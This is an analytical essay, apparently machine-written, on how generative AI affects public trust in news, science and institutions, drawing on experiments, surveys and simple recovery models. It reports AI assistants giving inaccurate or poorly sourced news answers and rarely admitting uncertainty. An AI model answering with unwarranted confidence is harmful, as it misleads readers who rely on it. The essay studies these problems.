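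Editors lose some trust at once if they label AI use honestly, but they risk a scandal later if they hide it. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a Reuters Institute survey in six countries, found that people expect AI to make news cheaper and faster to produce, but less transparent and less trustworthy.

Scientists have a similar problem with invented references. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 of them in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They appeared in roughly 50 of more than 4,800 papers, or about 1%. A false reference does not make a paper's findings wrong, but it shows that the authors cited something they had not read, which gives other researchers a reason to doubt the rest.

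STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because of a related worry. Its programme committee said that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers, submissions appear publicly under the authors' names, and one author of each paper must explain it in a video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

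These rules resemble what investors did after companies restated their earnings. A polished proof used to be good evidence that its authors understood the problem. Now that AI can supply the polish, the committee is asking for evidence that is harder to fake. It is too early to tell whether the rules will work.

### The liar's dividend in experiments

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2019, when realistic fake videos, or deepfakes, were still hard to make. They argued that the dividend would grow as the public learned more about deepfakes, so even a successful awareness campaign would help liars.

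Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a statement that the story was fake. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally.

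Among people who had read a written account of the scandal, the two statements raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who read a statement calling the story fake. Even people from the opposing party became somewhat more supportive.

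Among people who had watched a video of the remark, the same tactic produced a gain in only one of four comparisons, which tested the appeal to supporters just after the 2022 elections. The evidence that it helps to call a video a deepfake, the version of the liar's dividend that depends on AI, is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the older claim that a newspaper has printed fake news.

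That result may already be out of date. The experiments ended in November 2022, and AI tools have since made it possible for almost anyone to make convincing fake video. Between the first experiment and the fourth, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. If people discounted the politicians' excuse because they thought video was hard to fake, the excuse should work better now. Settling this would require repeating the experiment.

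Schiff and colleagues also expected claims of fakery to reduce trust in the media in general, but found no significant effect compared with silence. Trust was already low, at between 23% and 33% among people who saw no response, which left less room for it to fall. Trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of fakery than after an apology. But an apology confirms that journalists got the story right, so the difference may exist because the apology raised trust, rather than because the claim of fakery lowered it.

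Calling a story fake won the politician more support than apologising, but not significantly more than a plain denial. Fuoli and colleagues found a similar result with the invented company Renergi, where denial worked better than apology without any mention of fakes. Part of the liar's dividend may therefore be the advantage that denial already had. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking can eliminate the gain in support. All these measurements followed a single statement, though, and years of hearing politicians call true stories fake could have a larger effect.

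Fakes can also do harm by convincing people. Participants in an experiment in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) rated how much they trusted false news articles about climate change, gender and vaccines. They trusted AI-written and human-written articles equally, except that they trusted anti-vaccine articles more when AI wrote them. This suggests that AI mainly makes false articles cheaper to produce, and only sometimes makes them more persuasive.

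### Doubt that sent readers back to a newspaper

If fakes make people doubt everything, people should rely less even on honest newspapers. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 people took a short quiz on the newspaper's website or through an e-mail to subscribers. Half of them saw three pairs of pictures and had to identify the ones generated by AI. The other half saw similar pictures, all real, and had to name the countries where they were taken.

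Readers who took the AI quiz got 28% of the answers right, hardly better than guessing among the four options, while those who took the geography quiz got 88% right. The table shows what happened next in the AI group, compared with the geography group.

| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | +0.31 standard deviations |
| Trust in news outlets and platforms | −0.05 standard deviations |
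| Amount readers said they would pay for news | No clear change |
| Daily visits to the paper's website, first three days | +2.5% |
| Subscribers remaining after five months | +1.1 percentage points |

Stated trust and reliance moved in opposite directions. Readers trusted the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself about 0.02 points less on a scale that runs to 3, yet they visited it more and about a third fewer cancelled. In an earlier abstract, Campante and colleagues put the overall loss of trust at 0.1 standard deviations, which is still small.

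They explain the result by assuming that readers want accurate information and compare outlets with one another. Suppose a good newspaper has an error level of 1 and its rivals have 3. AI fakes add 2 to the rivals' errors but only 1 to the newspaper's, because it checks its material and keeps out half of the new errors. The newspaper is now at 2 and its rivals are at 5. It is less reliable than before, so readers are right to trust it a little less, but they have more reason to use it because the gap between it and its rivals has widened from 2 to 3.

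The extra visits faded within about two weeks, while the effect on subscriptions grew over the five months. Readers may simply have enjoyed the AI quiz more. To check, the researchers left out people who had taken other surveys on the website, and the results hardly changed. In the geography group, people who found their quiz hard also behaved no differently from people who found it easy.

The participants' response is not a good guide to how a whole country would respond. Around 94% of them already subscribed to the newspaper, and they rated their trust in it at 2.9 out of 3 before any doubt arose. Visits rose among heavy readers but did not change among light ones. People who have no newspaper they trust might only become more doubtful.

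The loss of trust may also have been brief. Campante and colleagues ran a follow-up survey in February 2026 with a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust in any outlet. But almost everyone in that sample gave the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* the top trust rating (the average was 2.997 out of 3), so the survey could hardly have detected a remaining loss of trust in the newspaper.

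### AI systems as sources of news

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries to test how reliably AI assistants answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

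They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common, in 31%, was poor sourcing, such as a missing link or one that did not support the claim. A fifth of the answers had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini did far worse than the other three, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. In one answer, about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it quoted a satirical radio sketch as if it were news.

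In the 45% figure, a missing link counts as a significant problem even when the answer is correct, and the judges worked for organisations that compete with AI for the public's attention. The companies have also since replaced the models tested. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% between two rounds of tests.

Performance also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Answers about stable facts were much more reliable than answers about fast-moving stories, so the two don't warrant the same level of trust.

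Only 20% of people worldwide trust news from AI chatbots, according to Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, compares this with 22% for social media, 32% for search engines and 37% for news overall. In Britain, 6% trust chatbots' answers, according to the trade publication Press Gazette.

However, low trust in AI does not mean that trust has fallen. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, although it did not grow in the United States or Britain, and only 1% of people call AI their main source. Users have more experience of chatbots' errors than non-users, yet 44% of them trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. If errors were destroying the credibility of AI systems, we would expect use to fall or users to be more sceptical than non-users.

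Part of that gap must come from who chooses to use chatbots, since people who expect good answers are more likely to try one. The sampling trap can then keep non-users distrustful even as the systems improve. Users' higher trust could also come from good experiences or from failing to notice mistakes.

When AI makes a visible mistake, people may place some of the blame on other institutions. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. They were only predicting their own reactions, but if they are even partly right, a newspaper could lose trust over a scandal that it had no part in and could not prevent by reforming itself.

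### When people trust AI too much

The same BBC research found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries of information. This is hard to reconcile with the 6% who trust chatbots for news, though the questions differ, and people may see summarizing as a clerical task and news as something that needs judgment. British surveys can therefore support claims that the public trusts AI too much or too little.

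What people do with AI answers is better evidence of trust than how they rate the technology. Chatbots usually link to their sources, so users can check the answers. According to GIJN, 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) puts the figure for ChatGPT users at one in four. Both figures are self-reported and probably too high.

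The Reuters Institute found that people who do click were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify the news or learn about its source, though their most common reason was still to get more detail.

Another survey, reported in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), suggests that people's trust in an AI answer depends partly on which news organisations it cites. That finding is convenient for publishers, who want AI companies to pay them, but it fits what Bachmann and colleagues call transference, since trust in the news organisation carries over to the AI answer. It also creates a risk that readers will believe a false claim because a chatbot wrongly attributes it to a broadcaster they have good reason to trust.

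The systems also rarely warn users by declining to answer. They refused 0.5% of questions in the EBU's test, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. Answering every question with equal confidence would mislead people more than sometimes admitting ignorance.

### Forecasts of lasting damage

Some of the gloomiest predictions predate today's AI tools. In 2018 the technologist Aviv Ovadya warned of "reality apathy", in which people faced with endless fakes give up trying to work out what is true. A newspaper article from the same year, which Schiff and colleagues quote, warned that people could come to "regard everything as deception". Neither warning included a date or a probability.

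The apathy Ovadya forecasts would be an extreme case of the sampling trap, and would sustain itself even after the fakes stopped. The weakness of the argument is that it requires people to give up on everything at once. Readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* instead responded to doubt by turning to a source they already knew.

Jean Philip De Tender of the EBU made a similar prediction when the broadcasters published their test. According to The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, he said that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all", and that this can discourage them from taking part in democracy. He gave no time span either. His organisation wants governments to consider regulating how AI systems use news, so it benefits if the problem seems urgent, though that doesn't make the prediction wrong.

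Surveys show that many experts are worried, but not how long they expect the damage to last. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about the next thirty years, and 86% thought that the ease of spreading false information with AI deserved substantial or extreme concern. These answers don't measure how likely the researchers thought the harm was, and a researcher could give that answer while expecting people to adapt within five years.

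The World Economic Forum asked more than 900 experts to rank global risks for its 2025 report. They placed misinformation and disinformation first over two years and fifth over ten. The lower ranking probably reflects the growing weight of environmental risks, which took the top places over ten years, rather than a forecast of recovery.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, is more restrained. It describes the use of AI for manipulation as documented but not yet widespread, and says it may grow as the technology improves. It also warns that people tend to accept AI output without enough scrutiny. These forecasts are about exposure to harm and leave open whether trust would come back.

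The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) predicts more specifically that the continuing move to platforms and chatbots will lower general trust in news further, while many established news organisations keep the trust they have. On this account, average trust would rise again if people returned to newspapers and broadcasters, or came to trust chatbots more, even if newspapers changed nothing. According to the report, young people are unlikely to acquire their parents' habits. Of the 18- to 24-year-olds who had not read a newspaper in the past week, 56% had never read one regularly.

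### The case that the fears are overblown

In 2023 the misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown, for three reasons. First, AI can produce more false content, but most people pay little attention to misinformation, and those who want it can already find plenty. Second, AI can make false content more convincing, but crude fakes and genuine pictures with false captions already work well enough. Third, AI can tailor messages to individuals, but there is little evidence that this makes them much more persuasive.

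Other work supports the point about exposure. *Echoes of Doubt* cites Acerbi, Altay and Mercier's finding that internet users encounter misinformation less often than most people assume, although public concern about it is high. Schiff and colleagues also mention studies in which false news made up only a small part of what people read.

If that is right, alarm about fakes could do more harm than the fakes. Someone who sees 95 true news items and 5 false ones might believe 60% of the true items and 30% of the false. If AI doubles the number of false items, this person believes 1.5 more of them. If constant warnings instead reduce belief in true news from 60% to 55%, the person stops believing nearly five true items. The AI quiz was a small real example of such a warning. It lowered trust in every outlet and platform that Campante and colleagues asked about.

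Simon, Altay and Mercier expected so little damage that they did not need to assume anything about recovery. But most of their argument concerns whether fakes persuade people. Even rare and unpersuasive fakes could give a dishonest politician an excuse to dismiss real evidence. Averages are also a poor guide to a crisis, when a single disputed video can do serious harm. Schiff and colleagues describe how a video showed Gabon's president looking healthy, and the allegation that it was a deepfake helped to provoke an attempted coup. The country had little independent means of checking the video.

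The argument also dates from before AI video became cheap and realistic, and before a billion people had a chatbot. Its premise that demand limits misinformation could still hold, because people still have only so many hours in the day. The argument also assumes that existing fakes are already good enough, which is less certain, at least for video, because the difficulty of faking video seems to have made it harder to dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

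### Forecasts that AI will improve public knowledge

Optimists point out that AI systems can correct people as well as mislead them. In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with an AI system that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the change was still there two months later. Few interventions in this field have had effects that lasted so long. However, the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and committed believers may not choose to have such a conversation on their own.

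Ordinary chatbots have also done well at spotting foreign propaganda. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. In one example, described in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), Russia had shelled a monastery in Kyiv and Russia's supporters had blamed Ukraine. The testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and every chatbot caught the false premise.

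Weeks later, Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported a less favorable result from the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF). Both findings can be true, because a chatbot may reject a well-known lie when asked about it directly and still draw on a propaganda outlet when answering other questions.

Whether people trust AI too much depends partly on how it compares with search engines. A chatbot with significant faults in a third of its answers is a poor substitute for careful reporting, but it could be better than a search page that repeats propaganda without comment. A third of people who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that they ask the chatbots how reliable a source is. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low.

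Such hopes rest on an unusual view of recovery, in which people could become better informed through AI even if they never regained trust in the newspaper or health agency that lost it. For that to happen, people would have to trust AI systems for good reasons, and governments or companies would have to let those systems contradict them.

It would also require somebody to keep reporting the news. Chatbots answered the EBU's questions largely from journalists' work, and the *Financial Times* has said that 25–30% fewer readers now reach it through search. Campante and colleagues are more hopeful, because in their model, as fakes spread, trustworthy outlets become more valuable and can charge more. But that model covers newspapers that readers visit themselves, and a reader who gets the same facts from a chatbot may never learn which newspaper reported them.

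## What past recoveries imply for forecasts about AI

Most forecasts of the damage AI will do to trust give no date, measure or probability. Past scandals can help forecasters supply these, because they show roughly how much trust institutions lose and how fast it returns. A past scandal is more useful the more closely it resembles what AI is likely to do.

### Starting from similar cases

Reference-class forecasting means predicting an outcome from how similar cases turned out, then adjusting for what is different this time. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who developed the theory behind it, argued that people who reason only from the details of their own plan tend to underestimate how long it will take and what it will cost. A council planning a bridge, for example, would find out how late earlier bridges were finished before studying its own timetable.

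Freitas-Groff (2023) used this approach in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* to estimate the risk of catastrophe from AI that outperforms people, while accepting that such a technology has no real precedent. Even a poor set of comparisons gives a forecaster a starting estimate to adjust.

Choosing a reference class is difficult because every case belongs to several. The Chicago Sun-Times list of invented books was an editing failure, a fabrication and a fault in a new technology. Recovery has also varied widely between cases. Spaniards' trust in politicians seemed to recover within months of the *El País* revelations, while citations to the earlier work of scientists with a retracted paper did not recover. A forecaster who picks whichever class suits the argument can therefore reach almost any conclusion. *Taboo “Outside View”*, a post about this habit, argues that people now use "outside view"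 for too many methods and should name the one they mean.

### Which past cases resemble the four routes

| How AI could damage trust | Closest past cases | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions publish false material through careless use of AI | Invented newspaper stories, retractions for honest mistakes | The same tool can fail at many institutions at once |
| Fakes make people doubt real evidence | Unfounded vaccine scares, the climate e-mails | Each scare had one subject, while fakes can keep coming on any subject |
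| AI systems lose credibility as sources | The dengue vaccine Dengvaxia | Vaccines had decades of public trust to lose |
| People trust AI too much | Siemens before the police raids, Der Spiegel before its fraud came to light | Researchers know only about the deceptions that somebody exposed |

Past scandals apply most closely to careless use of AI, because an identifiable institution fails and can investigate, correct the error and change its procedures. The newspaper frauds suggest that general trust in the news will barely change, but the retractions suggest that individual authors' reputations may suffer for years, especially if readers believe they were deceived.

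Vaccine scares are a reasonable guide to the second route because the health services had mostly done nothing wrong, yet parents took years to return to vaccination. They offer little help with the liar's dividend, the advantage a politician gains from being able to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Such dismissals damage trust in a kind of evidence rather than in an institution, and no study has tracked people's trust in video through a loss and a recovery.

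How far distrust spreads from one AI system to others depends largely on how people group them. In the six studies in *Once bitten, twice shy*, people who had just been betrayed trusted a newcomer less, but only if the newcomer shared a group label with the culprit. By that reasoning, one chatbot's mistakes could reduce trust in every product sold as "AI", but not in a search engine that uses the same technology under another name.

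If people trust AI too much, past cases can only suggest how long that misplaced trust might last, because recovery starts after trust has fallen. Siemens paid bribes for at least a decade before the police raids, and a Der Spiegel reporter invented material for years. Frauds that nobody discovered may have lasted longer. AI's wrong answers about public facts should be discovered sooner than secret bribes, since anyone can check them.

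The move from newspapers to platforms and chatbots is unlike any of the scandals. No source has failed, so an apology or a reform would have nothing to repair.

### A model of repeated scandals

AI may cause many scandals in quick succession, whereas most studies of recovery follow a single one. A simple model connects the two. Suppose each scandal lowers trust by *d* percentage points, half of the remaining loss disappears every *h* years, and *r* scandals happen per year. In the long run, trust will be below its scandal-free level by:

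average deficit = *d* × *r* × *h* ÷ 0.69

A 10-point loss of trust with a half-life of five years adds up to 10 × 5 ÷ 0.69, or about 72 point-years, where a point-year is one percentage point of trust missing for one year. The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, which enters the formula because the loss keeps halving. If such a scandal happens once a decade, the average deficit is 72 ÷ 10, or about 7 points, and if one happens every year, it is about 72 points.

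The next table gives the average deficit, in percentage points, for 10-point scandals with other half-lives.

| Half-life | One scandal a decade | One every two years | One a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.7 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 7 | 14 |
| 5 years | 7 | 36 | 72 |
| 15 years | 22 | 108 | 216 |

A half-life of five years is near the middle of the range from past recoveries. Measured from the lowest point, the recoveries in HPV vaccination imply half-lives from about two and a half years in Denmark to eight and a half in Japan. The partial recovery of American confidence in scientists since 2023 implies about four years. A ten-point loss, however, is large for a whole class of institutions. General trust in the news fell by at most three points between polls taken before and after the Blair and Relotius frauds.

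Only the product of *d* and *r* matters, so ten scandals that each lower trust by one point do as much damage as one that lowers it by ten. This is important for AI because careless use will probably produce many small failures and few spectacular ones. The deficit also takes time to build. With a half-life of five years, half of it appears in the first five years and three-quarters in the first ten.

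### Why yearly scandals would not cost 72 points

An institution that 70% of people trust cannot lose 72 points, so the model must change when scandals become frequent. The smallest correction is to let each scandal remove a share of the remaining trust. If each scandal removes one-seventh of it (10 points out of 70 at the start), yearly scandals would leave trust at about 34%, a loss of about 36 points instead of 72.

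Scandals may also do less damage as they become more common. Kumlin and Esaiasson (2011), in *Scandal Fatigue?*, studied elections in Western Europe from 1977 to 2007. Major scandals were unusual in election campaigns at the start of the period but affected nearly half of them by the end. At first, people were less satisfied with democracy after an election with a major scandal, but this effect faded over time. This seems to be because the scandals changed, not because people got used to them. People reacted much as before to any given type, and scandals involving several politicians and parties still did harm. AI scandals might therefore do less damage as they multiply if most are minor, but a series of serious ones could do as much as ever.

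*Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* describes a more direct kind of habituation. Researchers texted headlines about corporate misconduct to 607 Americans. After 15 days, participants judged that misconduct less unethical than misconduct they had not read about before. According to Vanderbilt University (2023), each additional repetition had a smaller effect. The result may not apply to new AI failures, because the experiment repeated identical headlines. Habituation is also not clearly good, because people who no longer mind an institution's errors may keep relying on it.

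Habituation can also be rational. In the Food Testing Office example, fraud cut a citizen's confidence from 90% to 31% because fraud was 20 times as likely at an unreliable office as at a reliable one. Suppose instead that AI errors become so common that 50% of reliable offices and 80% of unreliable ones have one each year. An error is then only 1.6 times as likely at an unreliable office, and confidence falls from 90% to 85%.

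Trust may also have a floor below which it rarely falls. *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Americans' average confidence in national institutions had been below 30% for five years running. A floor could explain this long flat stretch, but so could rises and falls that cancel out. If trust in the news media has a floor, it is very low, since only 8% of Republicans trusted the media in 2025.

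Finally, people may rely more on a few sources they still trust. Rozansky (2026), in *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High*, reports that Americans' confidence in their own doctors has held up while their confidence in health institutions has declined. A scandal can even improve the standing of an institution that had no part in it. *Political Scandals and Vertical Contagion* reports an experiment on Partygate, the scandal over parties in British government buildings during Covid-19 lockdowns. The scandal lowered trust in politicians at the UK level and raised it at the Scottish level. If people shift their trust to other sources that are reliable, the loss to society is smaller than the loss to the institution they stopped trusting.

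### Losses that never heal

In the model so far, every loss of trust fades completely. Suppose instead that a share of each loss is permanent. If one scandal a decade lowers trust by 10 points, and the temporary part of the loss has a half-life of five years, the average deficit grows as follows.

| Years | No permanent share | 20% permanent | 50% permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 6 points | 8 points |
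| 25 | 7 points | 11 points | 16 points |
| 50 | 7 points | 16 points | 29 points |

The permanent share makes little difference in the first ten years but is the main factor after fifty. Forecasters who disagree about its size may therefore make almost the same predictions for 2035 and very different ones for 2075.

There is some evidence that part of the loss of trust is permanent. In an earlier working paper, Kumlin and Esaiasson found that both past and recent scandal elections had lasting negative effects on satisfaction with democracy. Solé-Ollé and Sorribas-Navarro found that distrust in Spanish towns persisted after people's perceptions of corruption had returned to normal. The rebound in American Democrats' trust in the news by 2018 is evidence against a permanent loss.

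Researchers rarely follow a scandal for long enough to tell a permanent loss of trust from a slow recovery. Suppose one loss has a half-life of 15 years, and another is half permanent, with a half-life of five years for the rest. After ten years, both have shrunk to 63% of their original size. The difference becomes clear only later, with 25% of the first loss and 51% of the second remaining after thirty years. In simulations in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025), recovery after 10 periods was also often a poor guide to recovery after 100. The simulations include a ceiling on trust that past violations lower and that rises again only gradually.

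Even "permanent" distrust can fade as new generations replace the people who carry it. If newcomers start with full trust and the affected people leave the adult population over 60 years, the permanent part of the deficit levels off. If one scandal a decade cut trust by 10 points, and 20% of each loss were permanent, that part would level off at about 6 points.

### Scandals that cause more scandals

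The model also treats scandals as independent, although one often leads to another. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of government AI in which controversies can trigger others and also affect public trust, which affects later controversies.

A simplified version of the model shows why this could be serious. If each controversy triggers half a further one on average, every original failure leads to two in total, which doubles *r*. If it triggers 0.9 further ones, the total is ten. If it triggers one or more, the series never dies out and there is no long-run average to calculate. In the full model, a stable system becomes unstable only if the underlying rates change, for example if news of one failure starts to provoke more controversies than before. A single large shock is not enough. A society can be stable or unstable by this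 standard whether its trust is high or low. Lai and colleagues have not estimated the rates from data, so their results show what is possible but not whether any given country is stable.

Sobkowicz (2026), in *Below the Surface*, doubts that trust in science follows a smooth curve. He compares it to metal fatigue, arguing that damage can build up unseen while surveys still look healthy, and that trust can then collapse suddenly. He adds that science, unlike a metal beam, has opponents who choose where to attack. He does not claim that collapse is near, and says that nobody has yet developed reliable warning signs.

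Trust can fall suddenly. Democrats' trust in the CDC collapsed within a year, but this followed an open change of leadership and policy, so it does not look like the delayed effect of earlier damage that had gone unnoticed.

### What could slow recovery

An organisation that has failed can replace its leaders, which is the best-supported way to repair trust. An anonymous maker of fakes has no leaders to replace, and a newspaper cannot reform a chatbot that misquotes it. Trust plausibly returns more slowly when nobody can take responsibility, but no study has compared losses of trust that have a culprit with otherwise similar losses that have none.

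The evidence on continuing shocks is somewhat better, though it comes from the single survey in China. In that survey, corrective measures did not raise trust in cities that had already had a similar vaccine scandal. If AI failures recur, later promises to fix them may do little to raise trust.

AI can also make signs of repair easy to imitate. Even without AI, readers of the interview with the invented psychologist gave a token promise of reform almost as much credit as a serious one. In the Food Testing Office example, when an unreliable office passes half of its audits, five passes are enough to restore a citizen's confidence after a fraud. If AI helps the office fake its records well enough to pass 80% of the time, the citizen needs 18 passes. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) raises a similar worry about science. If AI agents draft and partly design papers, the public may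 ask whether the named authors understand their own claims. No evidence yet shows that faked signs of repair have slowed a real recovery.

The evidence on partisan conflict is stronger but mixed. By 2025, Republicans had regained only 17% of the confidence they had lost in scientists. But according to Fischer's figures, the partisan gap in trust in the mass media shrank from 43 points to 28 in one year because Republicans' trust rebounded. If AI becomes a partisan issue, trust in institutions that use it may rise and fall with elections, regardless of what those institutions do.

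### What could speed recovery

Fakes may increase demand for sources that check their material. Campante and colleagues estimate that the extra subscribers who stayed with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* after the AI quiz were worth about €456,000 a year. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* reports two experiments in which reading about misinformation lowered trust in news on social media but raised trust in print news.

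*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), by contrast, describes a future in which checking information costs more than people will pay, so they give up looking for the truth, a state it calls "epistemic learned helplessness". The German result is evidence against this for one newspaper's loyal readers. It does not show that non-subscribers would pay, or that the extra income would cover checking a growing number of fakes.

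Readers may not notice which outlets deserve the reward. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI-made picture. On average, demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little, and participants remembered poorly where the picture had come from. Outlets may therefore lose few readers by using AI pictures and gain few by paying for real photographs.

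Better checking tools could help people decide which stories to believe. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) found, in an experiment with 1,000 people, that AI-generated credibility scores altered how partisanship and distrust of institutions influenced judgements of political news. The scores had more effect than likes and shares. Such a tool can therefore be persuasive, and if its scores were wrong, it would spread misplaced trust just as effectively.

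AI that finds errors would probably make matters look worse before they improved. If AI doubled the chance of detecting fraud in the Food Testing Office example, more scandals would come to light, but each clean year would also be stronger evidence of honesty. Restoring confidence after a fraud would then take 15 clean years instead of 30. Nobody has tested whether the public would treat clean years as stronger evidence in this way.

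### Forecasts that can be checked

Forecasters already make checkable predictions about other AI risks. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in May and June 2026 to predict the cybercrime losses that Americans will report to the FBI. These losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert predicted $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The $24 billion difference is a rough estimate of how much rapid progress would add to losses compared with slow progress. None of the questions in the institute's summary was about trust in institutions.

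Fifty forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus answered *What will be the reported trust in government averaged across OECD countries*. Their median forecast was about 42%, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that the figure would fall between 40.5% and 44%. They evidently expected an average across many countries to change slowly.

The table restates three warnings about AI in this form. The first set of probabilities comes from past changes in trust or vaccination, and the second allows for what AI might add. All are rough judgements.

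| Forecast | Latest level | From the past record | Allowing for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| In September 2031, fewer than 25% of Americans tell Gallup they have a great deal or fair amount of trust in the mass media | 33% (September 2026) | 30% | 35% |
| In October 2030, fewer than 70% of Americans tell Pew they have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists | 77% (October 2025) | 15% | 20% |
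| After an AI-made scare cuts uptake of a vaccine by at least 10 points, coverage regains less than half of the loss within ten years of its lowest point | No baseline until a scare occurs | 20% | 30% |

The first forecast puts a number and a date on warnings that generative AI threatens trust in institutions, such as those in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026). According to Gallup, trust in the media has fallen by about 0.7 points a year since 1997, when it was 53%. If that trend continues, trust will be about 30% in 2031. But trust fell 12 points between 2020 and 2025, and rose 13 between 2016 and 2018, so a range of about 11 points either side is reasonable. With that range, the chance of a reading below 25% is nearly 30% even if AI has no effect. Trust rose in the latest reading, and Reed (2026), in *Americans’ trust in local and national news organizations increases*, reports a rise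 in Pew's surveys too.

The AI adjustment assumes that AI failures reduce trust in the news media by half a point a year, and that each loss halves every five years. This would lower the 2031 figure by about 2 points. That may be too large an adjustment, given how little the Blair and Relotius frauds changed trust.

Confidence in scientists has been steadier. It has stayed at or above 73% in every Pew survey since 2016, although it fell by 10 points between 2020 and 2025. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans’ confidence in scientists*, describes it as lower than before the pandemic, which is true compared with 2019 but not with 2016. A forecast that sets a fixed level in advance avoids disagreement over which year to use as the baseline.

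The vaccination forecast concerns behaviour and depends on a scare that may never happen. In six of the seven scares with usable figures, coverage regained at least half of what it had lost within about ten years of its lowest point, though Ireland and Japan may have only barely reached that level. The exception, the Brazilian state of Acre, reached its lowest point only in 2023 and may still recover. The adjustment for AI is larger for this forecast because new fakes could prolong a scare after investigators had answered the original claim.

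The past record gives no support for putting the first probability close to 100%, as someone who expects people to end up trusting nothing would. But 5% is too low, even for someone who thinks fears about AI are overblown, because trust in the news often moves that far for other reasons.

The adjustments for AI are the weakest part of the forecast. If AI failures lowered trust in the media by three points a year instead of half a point, the expected level in 2031 would fall to about 19%, and the chance of a reading below 25% would rise from 35% to about 75%. Past scandals don't rule out a decline that large, because none combined continuing fakes, many institutions failing at once and no one to hold responsible. Even a reading below 25% would not show that AI was the cause. To show that, researchers would need to compare countries or groups of people who had seen different amounts of AI-made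 material but had lived through the same politics.
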